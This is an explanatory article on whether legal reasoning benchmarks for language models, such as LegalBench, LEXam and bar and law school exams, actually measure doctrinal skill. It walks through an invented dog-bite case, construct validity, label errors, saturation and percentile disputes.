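# Legal reasoning benchmarks for language models, and whether they measure doctrinal skill

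## What is doctrinal skill, and what would a test of it have to show?

A legal reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of legal tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LegalBench collects 162 mostly short tasks on US law, while *BenGER*, by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), requires complete written solutions to German exam cases, and some benchmarks have a model research an open legal question. The results interest people outside research because judges and lawyers already use these models. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, recounts how a US federal judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case that depended on that word. A lawyer in another case filed a brief, written with ChatGPT, that cited more than half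 a dozen precedents that did not exist.

*Legal Methodology in Germany* (Zimmermann, 2022) describes legal doctrine as a finely tuned system of legal tenets that grows out of the methodical application of the law. It saves lawyers from going back to the considerations behind the law for every case. Doctrinal skill is the ability to use such a system to spot the legal issues in a set of facts, find and state the governing rules, apply them to the facts and justify the result. It excludes much of what lawyers do, such as calming a client or guessing what the other side will settle for.

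### One case, solved twice

An invented case shows the parts of the skill at work.

> For eight months Clara has housed, fed and walked her sister's dog while her sister works abroad. At a garden party the dog is asleep on the lawn. Jonas, a guest, steps back to make room for someone and treads on its tail. The dog bites his calf, and the wound needs six stitches. Jonas wants Clara to pay the doctor's bill.

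The law is invented too. A statute requires a dog's keeper to compensate anyone the dog injures, unless that person provoked it. In the one earlier decision, a court refused compensation to a man who had dangled meat in front of a chained dog until it bit him. The court remarked that people who set a dog off have themselves to blame.

American law students learn to write up such a case as issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC. The issue is whether Clara, who does not own the dog, must pay for the bite even though Jonas stepped on its tail. The rule is the statute, read together with the meat case. In the application, the student argues that Clara is the keeper, since the dog has lived with and depended on her for eight months, and that the bite is plainly an injury. The student adds that Jonas set the dog off by accident, whereas the man in the meat case tormented the animal on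 purpose and could have stopped at any moment. The conclusion is that Jonas did not provoke the dog and Clara must pay.

*IRAC* (2021), a handout from Mitchell Hamline, a law school in Minnesota, recommends the standard form of IRAC for law school exams and the bar exam, because it suits problems with many issues that black-letter law (the settled, basic rules) largely resolves. The school teaches a more advanced version for office memoranda. So IRAC is partly an exam technique, even in legal education.

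German students solve the case by subsumption: they show, element by element, whether the facts meet the requirements of a rule. Nagl and colleagues describe four steps. The *Obersatz* names the rule under examination as a hypothesis, the *Definition* interprets its elements, the *Subsumtion* ties the facts to those elements, and the *Ergebnis* states the result. (German lawyers also use *Subsumtion* for the whole method.) Here the hypothesis is that Clara owes Jonas compensation under the dog statute. This requires that she is the dog's keeper, that the dog injured Jonas and that he did not provoke it. A keeper is a person who has the care and control of an animal for more than a passing time. Clara has housed, fed and walked the dog for eight months, so she is its keeper. An injury is any harm to the body that is more than trivial, and a bite that needs six stitches is one. To provoke a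 dog is to goad it deliberately. Jonas accidentally trod on the sleeping dog's tail when he stepped back to make room for somebody, so he did not provoke it. The result is that Clara owes Jonas compensation.

This is the opinion style, or *Gutachtenstil*, in which the conclusion follows the reasoning. German judges put the result first. According to Zimmermann, German law faculties give the opinion style more prominence than general courses on legal method. A handout from the Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht, a German criminal law institute, tells students to keep the application as close to the facts as possible and to use their wording. Its model answer about a punch states that the blow to the head caused a laceration, the laceration caused pain, and the pain impaired B's physical well-being more than insignificantly, because stating that A hurt B is not enough.

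Both versions reach the same result, and writing either one requires knowledge of law, careful reading of the facts, and judgment. A student needs the legal knowledge before writing the first sentence. One who believes that only owners are liable will not see why the eight months matter, and may conclude that Jonas's claim is against the sister. Touro Law's *Learning to Work With IRAC* makes the same point, telling students that they need to know enough law to find the issue and that the form will never make up for a lack of knowledge. Reading the facts means noticing that the dog was asleep and that Jonas was making room for somebody, and tying each detail to the element it bears on. The word "provoked" requires judgment because the statute does not define it and the meat case does not settle its meaning, so the student has to choose a reading and give reasons.

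### Why some questions have two good answers

How a lawyer makes that choice depends partly on where the lawyer trained. A lawyer in a common-law system, such as the English or American one, would spend much of the effort on the meat case, trying to separate its *ratio decidendi*, the reason on which the decision rests, from any *obiter dictum*, a remark made in passing. If the decision rests on the man's cruelty, Jonas's lawyer can distinguish it, meaning show that it differs from the present case in a way that matters. If it rests on the broader idea that people who set a dog off bear the loss, Jonas loses unless a higher court overrules it. A lawyer trained on a code would start from the word itself, then ask how it fits the rest of the statute, what the legislators intended and what purpose the exception serves. Zimmermann treats this as a difference in experience more than in kind. Lawyers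 in codified systems have more practice interpreting statutes, and common-law lawyers handle precedent with more refinement, but statutes are a growing source of law in common-law countries, and several areas of German law grew out of decided cases.

Neither approach guarantees a single answer. Suppose a second student defines provocation as any act that would make an ordinary dog bite. This student argues that keepers are liable because animals are unpredictable, and that a dog is behaving predictably when it bites a grown man who stands on its tail. The broad remark in the meat case supports this argument, under which Jonas gets nothing. The first student's solution rests on the ordinary sense of the word and the second's on the purpose of the rule. Each is a defensible alternative to the other because both are legally tenable and consistently argued but reach different results.

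Many legal questions leave no room for disagreement. In notes for a course on German law at the University of Warwick, Nastoll practices the opinion style on the question of whether Tim may vote in a German federal election. The constitution sets the voting age at eighteen, so Tim's date of birth settles the question. Disagreement can arise when a rule uses a general word and it is unclear whether that word covers the facts.

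German law protects defensible alternative answers in examinations. Rozek (2023), in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*, traces this protection to two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court on examinations that control entry to a profession. Until then, the administrative courts had largely let examiners decide what was right or wrong, and no general principle stopped them from marking a tenable view as untenable. The Constitutional Court gave candidates an *Antwortspielraum*, a margin for their answers. Where a question leaves room for different views, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is tenable and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. But a candidate can argue a tenable view badly, and examiners keep their discretion to judge how persuasive the arguments are, how coherent the answer is and how heavily a mistake should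 count.

This makes legal answers hard to mark automatically. A guide for German universities from DH.NRW, a university network, warns that a single-choice question must not have more than one tenable option. To follow this rule, an exam writer has to drop the point about provocation or supply the definition in the question. Either way, the candidate no longer exercises the judgment that made the case hard. With free-text answers, whoever writes the rubric must decide how many marks to give the second student's solution.

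### What construct validity asks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark down into a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key exactly. For a legal benchmark, the phenomenon might be doctrinal skill, the task a set of cases like Clara's, and the metric the points a grader awards. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, without assessing construct validity.

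The idea comes from psychology, where people have argued for decades about what makes a test valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three main accounts. Denny Borsboom's requires that the ability exist in the test-taker and cause the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) define an ability by its network of relations to other abilities and to observable tasks, and they check a test by asking whether its scores fit that network. Freiesleben prefers this last account for language models because it can be used without settling whether a model "possesses" reasoning. It also rules out equating an ability with any single task. That seems right for law, since a model that can say whether Clara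 is a keeper has done one piece of legal reasoning, and that doesn't show how much else it can do.

In practice, a legal benchmark must meet four demands to have construct validity. Its tasks should cover the skill (content validity). If a test supplies the statute and the only question is whether Clara is the keeper, it leaves out finding the rule and deciding what provocation means, a gap that psychologists call construct underrepresentation. The benchmark's scores should agree with other measures of the same skill, such as law professors' marks for the same models' essays (convergent validity). They should agree less closely with measures of other skills, such as reading comprehension or fluent writing (discriminant validity). They should also predict how well a model does in real legal work (predictive validity). This is more likely if the tasks resemble that work, which psychologists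 call ecological validity.

Two legal benchmarks can agree even if neither measures doctrinal skill. Kearns finds that when statisticians extract common abilities from a large collection of benchmark results, those abilities are often a proxy for model size. Bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything. So if two legal benchmarks rank twenty models in the same order, both may be measuring doctrinal skill, or both may be measuring size, in which case a chemistry quiz would produce much the same ranking. Only a comparison with a non-legal test like the chemistry quiz can distinguish these explanations, so evidence that legal benchmarks rank models differently from non-legal tests deserves more weight than evidence that legal benchmarks agree with each other.

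Bean and colleagues checked how far benchmark builders attend to any of this. They started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search, followed by screening by a language model and then by hand, left 445 articles that each presented a new or substantially changed benchmark, and 29 experts coded them. Most of the articles (78.2 percent) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2 percent took items from human exams or other existing sources. For at least part of the scoring, 81.3 percent used exact matching against an answer key, which would work for Tim's right to vote but not for Jonas's claim. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of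 construct validity. Since 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, some published rankings may rest on differences that chance alone could produce.

The review covers benchmarks of every sort, and legal ones may be better or worse than the average. It left out specialist venues and industry labs' unreviewed releases, where a legal benchmark might well appear. Its categories also left room for interpretation. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Still, Bean and colleagues' recommendation to measure each component of an ability separately fits the law closely. A single total doesn't show whether an answer to Jonas's claim lost ten points because the model never saw that Clara is not the owner, or because it saw this and then skipped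 the application.

### What else could produce a high score

Besides doctrinal skill, the most familiar explanation for a correct answer is recall. Benchmark questions and their answers often end up in the text on which developers train models, a problem known as contamination. Bean and colleagues point out that partial answers or closely related material can be enough, even without an exact copy. If Clara's case had appeared in a casebook, a model might reproduce the printed solution without working anything out. Testers can check for this by using new cases, or by changing a fact that matters, so that Jonas stamps on the tail on purpose, and seeing whether the model's conclusion changes. They can also make changes that should not matter, such as a paraphrase or a new name. Studies that Kearns cites have found that such changes can shift benchmark scores drastically.

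A model may also answer a multiple-choice question correctly by elimination. If two of four options misstate who can be liable and a third contradicts the facts, the model can pick the fourth without knowing what provocation means. Asking the same question without the options, or asking for the legal ground as well as the result, would expose this.

Free-text answers prevent that shortcut but allow others. A model trained on thousands of legal opinions can imitate their style, including the opening hypothesis and the closing "therefore". Nagl and colleagues warn that surface fluency can mask a missing *Subsumtion* step. For example, an answer might define a keeper perfectly and then conclude that Clara is one without mentioning the eight months. Scoring answers by overlap in wording makes this problem worse. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) finds that ROUGE-L,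 a common measure of how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer, cannot adequately capture legal reasoning when used alone. "Jonas provoked the dog" and "Jonas never provoked the dog" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings.

Length can also raise an answer's score. Suppose an answer to Clara's case also discusses negligence, contract law and the sister's liability. It will mention more of the points on a grader's list than a short answer that goes straight to the statute, and it can score higher if the grader doesn't deduct marks for irrelevant material. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much of a model's lead comes from length alone.

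The last possible explanation for a high score is that the grader may be generous. A mean of 80 out of 100 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same grader gives a fluent but wrong answer, especially when the grader is itself a language model. Human marks are not a fixed standard either, since experts can give the same legal answer very different grades. Nagl and colleagues therefore had three people mark each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them, and checked whether their model grader differed from the human marks more than the humans differed from one another.

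## What do short-answer benchmarks such as LegalBench test?

Many legal benchmarks, of which LegalBench is the best known, consist of closed-format tasks, which have a fixed answer, such as yes or no, that a program can check. They use this format because it makes grading fast and consistent and avoids most disputes about it.

Short-answer legal benchmarks are older than chatbots. CaseHOLD (2021) contains more than 53,000 legal holdings, the rulings for which later courts cite a case. A model reads a passage from a US court opinion and picks the holding that belongs there from five candidates. LexGLUE (2022) combined seven existing English-language datasets, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* puts its size at about 235,000 items. In those years researchers usually trained a model on many labelled examples of a task before testing it. Large language models can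 pick up a task from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, so a benchmark no longer needs a large training set, and a lawyer can write a usable test by hand. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues built LegalBench (2023) on that basis. LawBench (2024), a Chinese benchmark of the same generation, has roughly 10,000 questions.

### How LegalBench came together

Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published the project's first 44 tasks in an earlier paper, also called *LegalBench*, and called for more. A year later the benchmark had 162 tasks, drawn from 36 collections of legal text. Some tasks come from older datasets that the team divided into smaller questions. For example, CUAD, a set of annotated contracts, became 38 yes-or-no tasks, one for each type of clause. Other tasks come from legal scholars who had coded documents for their own research and never released the results. Contributors, including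 practising lawyers and law professors, wrote the rest for the project, and the team checked submissions for legal correctness. The average task has 563 questions. Of the 162 tasks, 112 have only two possible answers, and only seven let the model answer in its own words.

Guha and colleagues sort the tasks into six types:

| Type | Tasks | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Issue spotting | 17 | Decides whether some facts raise a particular legal issue |
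| Rule recall | 5 | States a rule or answers a question about it |
| Rule conclusion | 12 | Gives the outcome of some facts under a given rule |
| Rule application | the same 12 | Explains that outcome |
| Interpretation | 118 | Finds or classifies what a contract, policy or statute provides |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Identifies the function of a piece of legal argument |

The first four task types follow the steps of IRAC. A student writing an IRAC answer works through all the steps on one set of facts, but each LegalBench task isolates a single step, which leaves out much of what a full answer requires.

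In one issue-spotting item, someone writes on a legal forum that social services, which supports them, has asked for twelve months of bank information, and they don't understand why. The model must say whether the post discusses public benefits and social services, and the correct answer is yes. A lawyer who heard this story from a client would have to work out which areas of law it touches, but the model only has to confirm the area named in the question. The equivalent for Clara's case would be to ask whether it concerns liability for animals, which anyone could answer from the word "dog".

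The hearsay task is harder. US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made out of court that a party introduces to prove that what it asserts is true. In one item, the issue is whether Gerald was alive immediately after Kathryn attacked him, and the evidence is his statement "I was attacked by Kathryn." The correct answer is that this is not hearsay, because any words from Gerald, even false ones, would show that he was alive. Reasoning to that answer requires separating what the statement asserts from what it is supposed to prove, which is real application of law to fact. The task does not test finding the rule or applying the many exceptions under which courts admit hearsay. A model also gets full marks if it reaches the correct answer through a false rule, such as that victims' statements never count as hearsay.

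The item most similar to the problem with the word "provoked" is about insurance. Jason's policy covers identity theft, except theft connected with the policyholder's business. Jason sells cars. Hackers get into his home WiFi, steal his social security number and take out loans in his name. The answer key lists "It's ambiguous", because the crowd workers whose votes the team used had not settled on an answer. A model therefore gets the point for answering that "connected" is unclear, without having to choose a reading and defend it as a lawyer would. American courts often read an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer, so the legal answer may well be that Jason is covered.

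Rule application is the only type of LegalBench task that requires reasons, and an answer key cannot grade it. Guha and colleagues had a law-trained person check three models' explanations against a guide. For example, if Alice sells Bob her bike, the Uniform Commercial Code governs the contract because it covers sales of goods. An explanation that gives only the rule and the result counts as correct, but it must also say that a bike is a good to count as analysis. GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 scored 78.0 and 79.5 percent when only the outcome counted, and 44.2 and 59.0 percent on analysis. The comparison is rough because the grader saw only a sample of the answers on some tasks, but a gap of about 15 points is large for two models that scored almost the same on outcomes.

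### Where scores stand

In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, had scores that ranged from 59.2 percent on rule recall to 89.9 percent on rule conclusion. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, keeps a current *LegalBench* ranking. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led 151 models with 88.56 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. The top ten were within 1.6 points of one another. GPT 5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was only 2.5 points behind the leader.

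Vals AI ranks the models by overall accuracy and charts the results for each type of question. It does not state which of the 162 tasks it runs, or whether it gives equal weight to each task, each question or each type of reasoning. The 2023 results show that the weighting can change which model scores higher. If rule application is left out and the other five types count equally, Claude-1 beats GPT-3.5 by 66.3 to 64.9. If every task counts equally instead, interpretation makes up 73 percent of the total and GPT-3.5 leads by 70.6 to 67.1. If every question counted equally, two tasks about privacy policies and citizenship rules would supply more than a fifth of the score, and the hearsay task would supply about a thousandth.

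A score near 88 percent on 2,000 questions would have a sampling error of about 0.7 points, almost three times the gap between first and third place. The order of the top three models is therefore very weak evidence of which is best.

### Why the best models score alike

In its 1 October edition, Vals AI called LegalBench largely saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so high, or so close together, that it no longer separates them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

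The best models reach about 92 percent on issue spotting and on conclusions, and on some tasks they probably make no significant mistakes. These scores may reflect mastery, but some of the tasks are also easy. Six of the easy ones concern diversity jurisdiction, the power of US federal courts to hear a state-law dispute if no plaintiff comes from the same state as any defendant and more than $75,000 is at stake. In one example, Noah from Idaho and Elijah from Connecticut each sue Theodore from Wyoming on two claims, one for $57,000 and one for $16,000. Each plaintiff's claims total only $73,000, so there is no diversity jurisdiction. A computer program generated these items, and Guha and colleagues expect first-year law students to get them all right. Questions that every good model can answer add the same points to each model's total and so bring the totals closer together.

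Faulty labels, unlike easy questions, might explain why the totals stop at 88. If the answer key is wrong on 8 percent of the questions, a model that always gives the right answer scores 92, and the best models will cluster just below that. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) found a "substantial number" of flawed reference answers to LawBench's legal consultation questions, including wrong legal conclusions and misread statutes.

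LegalBench also has doubtful labels, including some in the examples that Guha and colleagues printed. In one task, a model has to identify the function of a paragraph from a court opinion. One paragraph reports two parties' argument that a Supreme Court decision should apply retroactively to their case. Its label is "Conclusion", which the task defines as the court's own conclusion. Another paragraph describes police officers watching a drug deal, arresting a man and finding a pistol, and the man later being charged. Its label is "Issue", though most readers would call it "Facts". This task belongs to rhetorical understanding, the type on which the best score in Vals AI's table is only 84 percent, so doubtful labels may partly explain the low score.

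Such labels are hard to get right. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from US case law sorted into similar categories, notes that one sentence may plausibly belong to several. A model flagged the sentences where its label differed from the human one, and people then reread those by hand. The same check would suit LegalBench. Somebody should reread the questions where the best models' answers agree with each other but not with the answer key.

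Sometimes the question is at fault. In one example from Vals AI, the model must say where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The answer key gives Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Vals AI marks an answer wrong for putting Rule 5 first and mentioning Rule 4 further down, though it concedes that both rules deal with notice and that the question only implies which kind of notice is meant. A careful lawyer would have asked which kind. A few bad examples don't establish an error rate, though, and how much of the missing 11 or 12 points comes from the answer key is unknown.

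Cleaning a benchmark's labels can also narrow what it tests. For *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark of 1,414 true-or-false items about the risks of using language models in courts, three attorneys reviewed every item independently and then met to settle their differences. The team dropped any item on which the attorneys could not agree. That should remove most wrong labels, but it also removes the questions on which competent lawyers differ. LegalBench has the same restriction by design, since Guha and colleagues confined it to questions with objectively correct answers, so both benchmarks would exclude Jonas's claim.

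### CaseLaw, retired twice

Another legal benchmark became too easy for models before LegalBench did. According to Vals AI's *CaseLaw*, this happened to the company's private benchmark on Canadian court cases when scores neared 90 percent. Vals AI and Jurisage, a legal technology startup, replaced it with CaseLaw v2, which has harder questions about decisions too recent for the models' training data. In some questions, a model receives several cases and must pick those that matter as precedent for a given situation. A language model grades the answers, so the format is not strictly closed.

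Vals AI has archived the second version too, again because performance has "saturated". Yet the final table, from 4 May 2026, is very different from the one for LegalBench. Grok 4.3 leads with 79.31 percent, GPT 5.1 has 73.42, GPT 4.1 has 69.88, and the last of the 54 models has 43.84. Even the best model could improve substantially, and scores vary widely between models. But newer models don't consistently score higher. GPT 4.1, from April 2025, beats the much newer GPT 5.5 by more than three points.

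The remaining questions may be very hard, the grader may reject good answers, or the score may depend heavily on obeying instructions such as replying only with an excerpt. The table doesn't show which of these is true, partly because the test set has just 104 questions. At that size, a score near 70 percent has a sampling error of about 4.5 points, more than the gap between third place and eleventh. In February 2026 Vals AI began to run the benchmark several times, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add questions.

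### What an answer key is good for

The first argument for closed formats is that they are quick and cheap to run. Gemini 4 Argon takes about 13 seconds per LegalBench question. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, where a model completes legal work with documents and spreadsheets, the same model takes 29 minutes and costs $10.55 per test, and it passes 27.08 percent of the tests. Closed-format benchmarks can still be expensive to build. CUAD puts the cost of labelling 500 contracts at about $2 million.

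Exact scoring also lets researchers repeat a test and compare models on the same terms, as long as they use the same prompt. Guha and colleagues found that changing the examples in the prompt could move a small model's score on one task by more than 20 points.

The best argument for short answers is that they can locate a specific failure. LegalBench's hearsay items are divided into five groups by type of facts. GPT-4 got 97 percent of the standard cases right, but only 45 percent of those in which a party offers the statement for some purpose other than to prove that it is true. That group has only 20 items, so the figure is imprecise, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and a lawyer can see from it what to check. An overall mark for an essay on evidence law would not have shown this weakness.

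However, the short-answer format leaves a lot untested. Random guessing scores about 50 percent on a yes-or-no task, and in 2023 several small models scored about that on issue spotting. One of them, Incite-Base, gave the same answer to every question on nine of the tasks. A model can also reach the right answer by relying on the wrong authority, and grading against an answer key will not detect the error. Above all, the person who wrote the question has already done much of the legal work by choosing the issue, usually supplying the rule, and removing whatever is open to dispute.

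In practice a lawyer has to work through the four IRAC steps in sequence, and an early mistake spoils the later steps. If a model gets each step right 92 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only about 72 percent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and tasks that test a single step cannot measure it.

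## What does passing a bar exam or a law school exam show?

In an exam essay, candidates get only the facts and have to find the issues, supply the law and argue for a result. Exams also let researchers compare models with people, and American states already use the bar exam to decide who may practise law. When OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it in 2023, journalists and legal scholars discussed what that meant for the future of the profession.

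### How GPT-4 passed the bar exam

Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which lasts twelve hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 come from six essays, and 80 come from two practical tasks. In each practical task, candidates use a file of facts and a small library of legal materials to write a document such as a memo. A total of 270 points is enough to pass in nearly all of these states, and a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another.

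In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on an official set of practice multiple-choice questions and on the essays and practical tasks from the July 2022 exam. GPT-4 got 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 68 percent for the average student and 49.2 percent for ChatGPT, the older model. Two of the researchers, a law professor and an attorney, marked the written answers together by comparing them with good answers from real candidates, which state bars publish. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks. On the exam's scale, GPT-4 scored 297 points (157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks), and ChatGPT scored 213.

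The essays show why GPT-4 earned the extra points. One question concerned expert testimony, which US federal courts admit only if it meets four conditions. GPT-4 identified all four and connected them to the facts, while ChatGPT missed one and discussed a rule outside the question's scope. But GPT-4 also misidentified who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, and it made an error about diversity jurisdiction, the subject of some of LegalBench's easiest items, in a case that another party had to join.

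The practical tasks are set in invented states whose law may contradict real law, so candidates have to rely on the supplied legal materials instead of what they already know. Katz and colleagues expected this to be hard for GPT-4, but it largely kept to the materials. Because recall helps little here, GPT-4's performance is better evidence that it can apply law to facts than its multiple-choice score, although there were only two tasks.

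The marks for the written answers are the weakest part of the result. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objects that the graders used no rubric, had no reported training in marking bar exams and did not at first mark blind. Nobody knows what scores the published good answers received, so resembling them doesn't establish a particular score. Still, GPT-4 passed by 27 points, so the essay marks would have to be very wrong for it to have failed.

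### One score, four percentiles

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score as 298 and placed it at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. But the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where it got this one. Martínez found a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues that mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam. One widely available chart, for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, puts 300 points at the 90th percentile.

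A score's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. The February median was about 264, so a score of 298 was higher than nearly all the others. In July, when most new graduates take the exam, the median was about 282, and a score of 298 was higher than only 68 percent of scores.

About 23 percent of July candidates nationally are repeating the exam, and they score lower than the rest. To exclude them, Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve. He took the mean, 287.6 points, from official averages and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate. By this estimate, GPT-4 scores higher than 62 percent of first-timers.

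The last step is to leave out everyone who failed. About 31 percent of first-timers on the curve score below 270, and GPT-4 beats them all. Without them, 69 of every 100 first-timers remain, and GPT-4 beats 31 of those, which puts it at the 45th percentile. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th, which is his figure for a score of 300.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
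|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's percentile on the written part falls so far in the last row because Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on that part, half of the pass mark, and GPT-4 scored only 140. Some real candidates score below 135 on the written part and still pass because they did well on multiple choice, so GPT-4's true rank among lawyers is probably a little higher than the 15th percentile.

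The right comparison group depends on the claim. Saying that GPT-4 passed doesn't require a percentile. The natural group for comparing it with lawyers is the people who passed, and the February candidates are a poor choice for almost any purpose. Even a high rank among those who passed would mean less than it seems to, because, as Martínez points out, candidates gain little from scoring above the pass mark. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but his calculations show how much the headline percentile depended on the choice of group.

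The group of test-takers also changes from year to year. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) reports that the national average on the multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. A model with the same score in both years would have ranked higher in 2026 without improving.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 scored 75.6 percent, almost exactly the original result. When he simply asked it to answer each question, it scored 70.9 percent, which is the 70th percentile among July candidates. With a detailed prompt that included sample questions and explained answers, it scored 79.5 percent, which is the 95th percentile.

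### LEXam and the effect of more options

The bar exam result is based on eight written assignments. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. They come from 340 exams in 116 courses at the University of Zurich between 2016 and 2023. The questions are in German or English and cover Swiss, European and international law. Each open question has a professor's reference answer and guidance on the reasoning expected, such as which issue to spot or which rule to recall and apply.

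GPT-5 scored highest on the open questions, with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 62.9. GPT-4o scored 56.9, and the smallest Llama model scored 10.0. Three language models graded each answer and only the lowest mark counted, which lowers the scores, so they are not equivalent to Zurich grades. The university's rules also kept students' results out of the dataset, so nobody can tell how an answer worth 70 points would have ranked in the class.

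The reference answers to the open questions are also short, averaging 248 words, whereas a full German case solution runs to many pages. Models did worse on questions specific to Swiss law than on general or international ones, and worse in German than in English. The German and English questions come from different exams, so the gap between them could be due to the language, the law or the difficulty of the questions.

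The multiple-choice questions allow a more exact experiment. A typical Zurich question lists several statements and asks which are correct. Suppose a question about Clara's case had five statements, such as "Clara is the dog's keeper" and "only an owner can be liable". Each statement is either right or wrong, so there are 32 possible combinations. Fan and colleagues gave models 385 five-statement questions with 4, 8, 16 or all 32 combinations as answer options. They always included the correct combination and chose the wrong ones at random.

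| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

Offering only four options lets someone with partial knowledge score well. A person who is sure about two of the five statements can usually rule out most of the wrong combinations. Guessing among the remaining options, that person would be right about 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all 32 combinations were offered, eight would always remain, and the same person would be right only one time in eight.

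Fan and colleagues conclude that ordinary multiple-choice tests may overstate models' ability. The table supports this, but 35.6 percent is a better result than it looks. A model that judged each statement separately and was right 81 percent of the time would get all five right about 35 percent of the time. The questions cover the same law in every column, but partial knowledge earns different amounts of credit. The longer lists also separate models better. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are practically tied with four options and ten points apart with 32, so adding options is one way to make a saturated test useful again.

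LEXam's main multiple-choice ranking uses 16 answer options per question. GPT-5.2 leads with 52.5 percent. Two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and Qwen3.5-plus, score 52.4 and 43.8 percent. The ranking for open questions includes only older models, so LEXam can't yet show whether the 2026 models write better legal answers than GPT-5.

All the models did much worse when a question asked which statements were incorrect, and the drop was especially large for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A law student who knows which statements are correct also knows which are incorrect, so part of the multiple-choice score depends on something other than knowledge of the law.

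### Grades in law school

Zurich had put these exams on a public website, so models may have seen them in training. A newly written final exam avoids this problem, and students' answers provide a comparison. Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*. They mixed ChatGPT's answers with students' answers in four courses at the University of Minnesota and graded them without knowing which were ChatGPT's. ChatGPT averaged a C+, a low pass.

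Professors at the University of Maryland have since given their own finals to newer models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between B+ and D. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025). A year later, GPT-5.5 got two A+s, three As, two apparent A-minuses and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

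The professors see a possible plateau and say that GPT-5.5 arguably did worse than o3, but that depends on the measure. GPT-5.5 has fewer A+s, but its average is slightly higher. If o3's two lowest grades are left out, o3 has the higher average. The professors' reasons for leaving them out are that one reflected a human error and the other came from a change in the law after o3's training data ended.

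Eight grades a year are too few to be conclusive, as the professors acknowledge. The exams and the students also differed between the two years, and a curve measures a model only against that year's class. o3 already earned three A+ grades, the highest possible, so the scale leaves little room to show further progress. It is unclear whether the professors graded blind. Even so, these grades are among the best evidence that models can write good exam answers, because the questions were new and the professors compared the answers with those of their own students.

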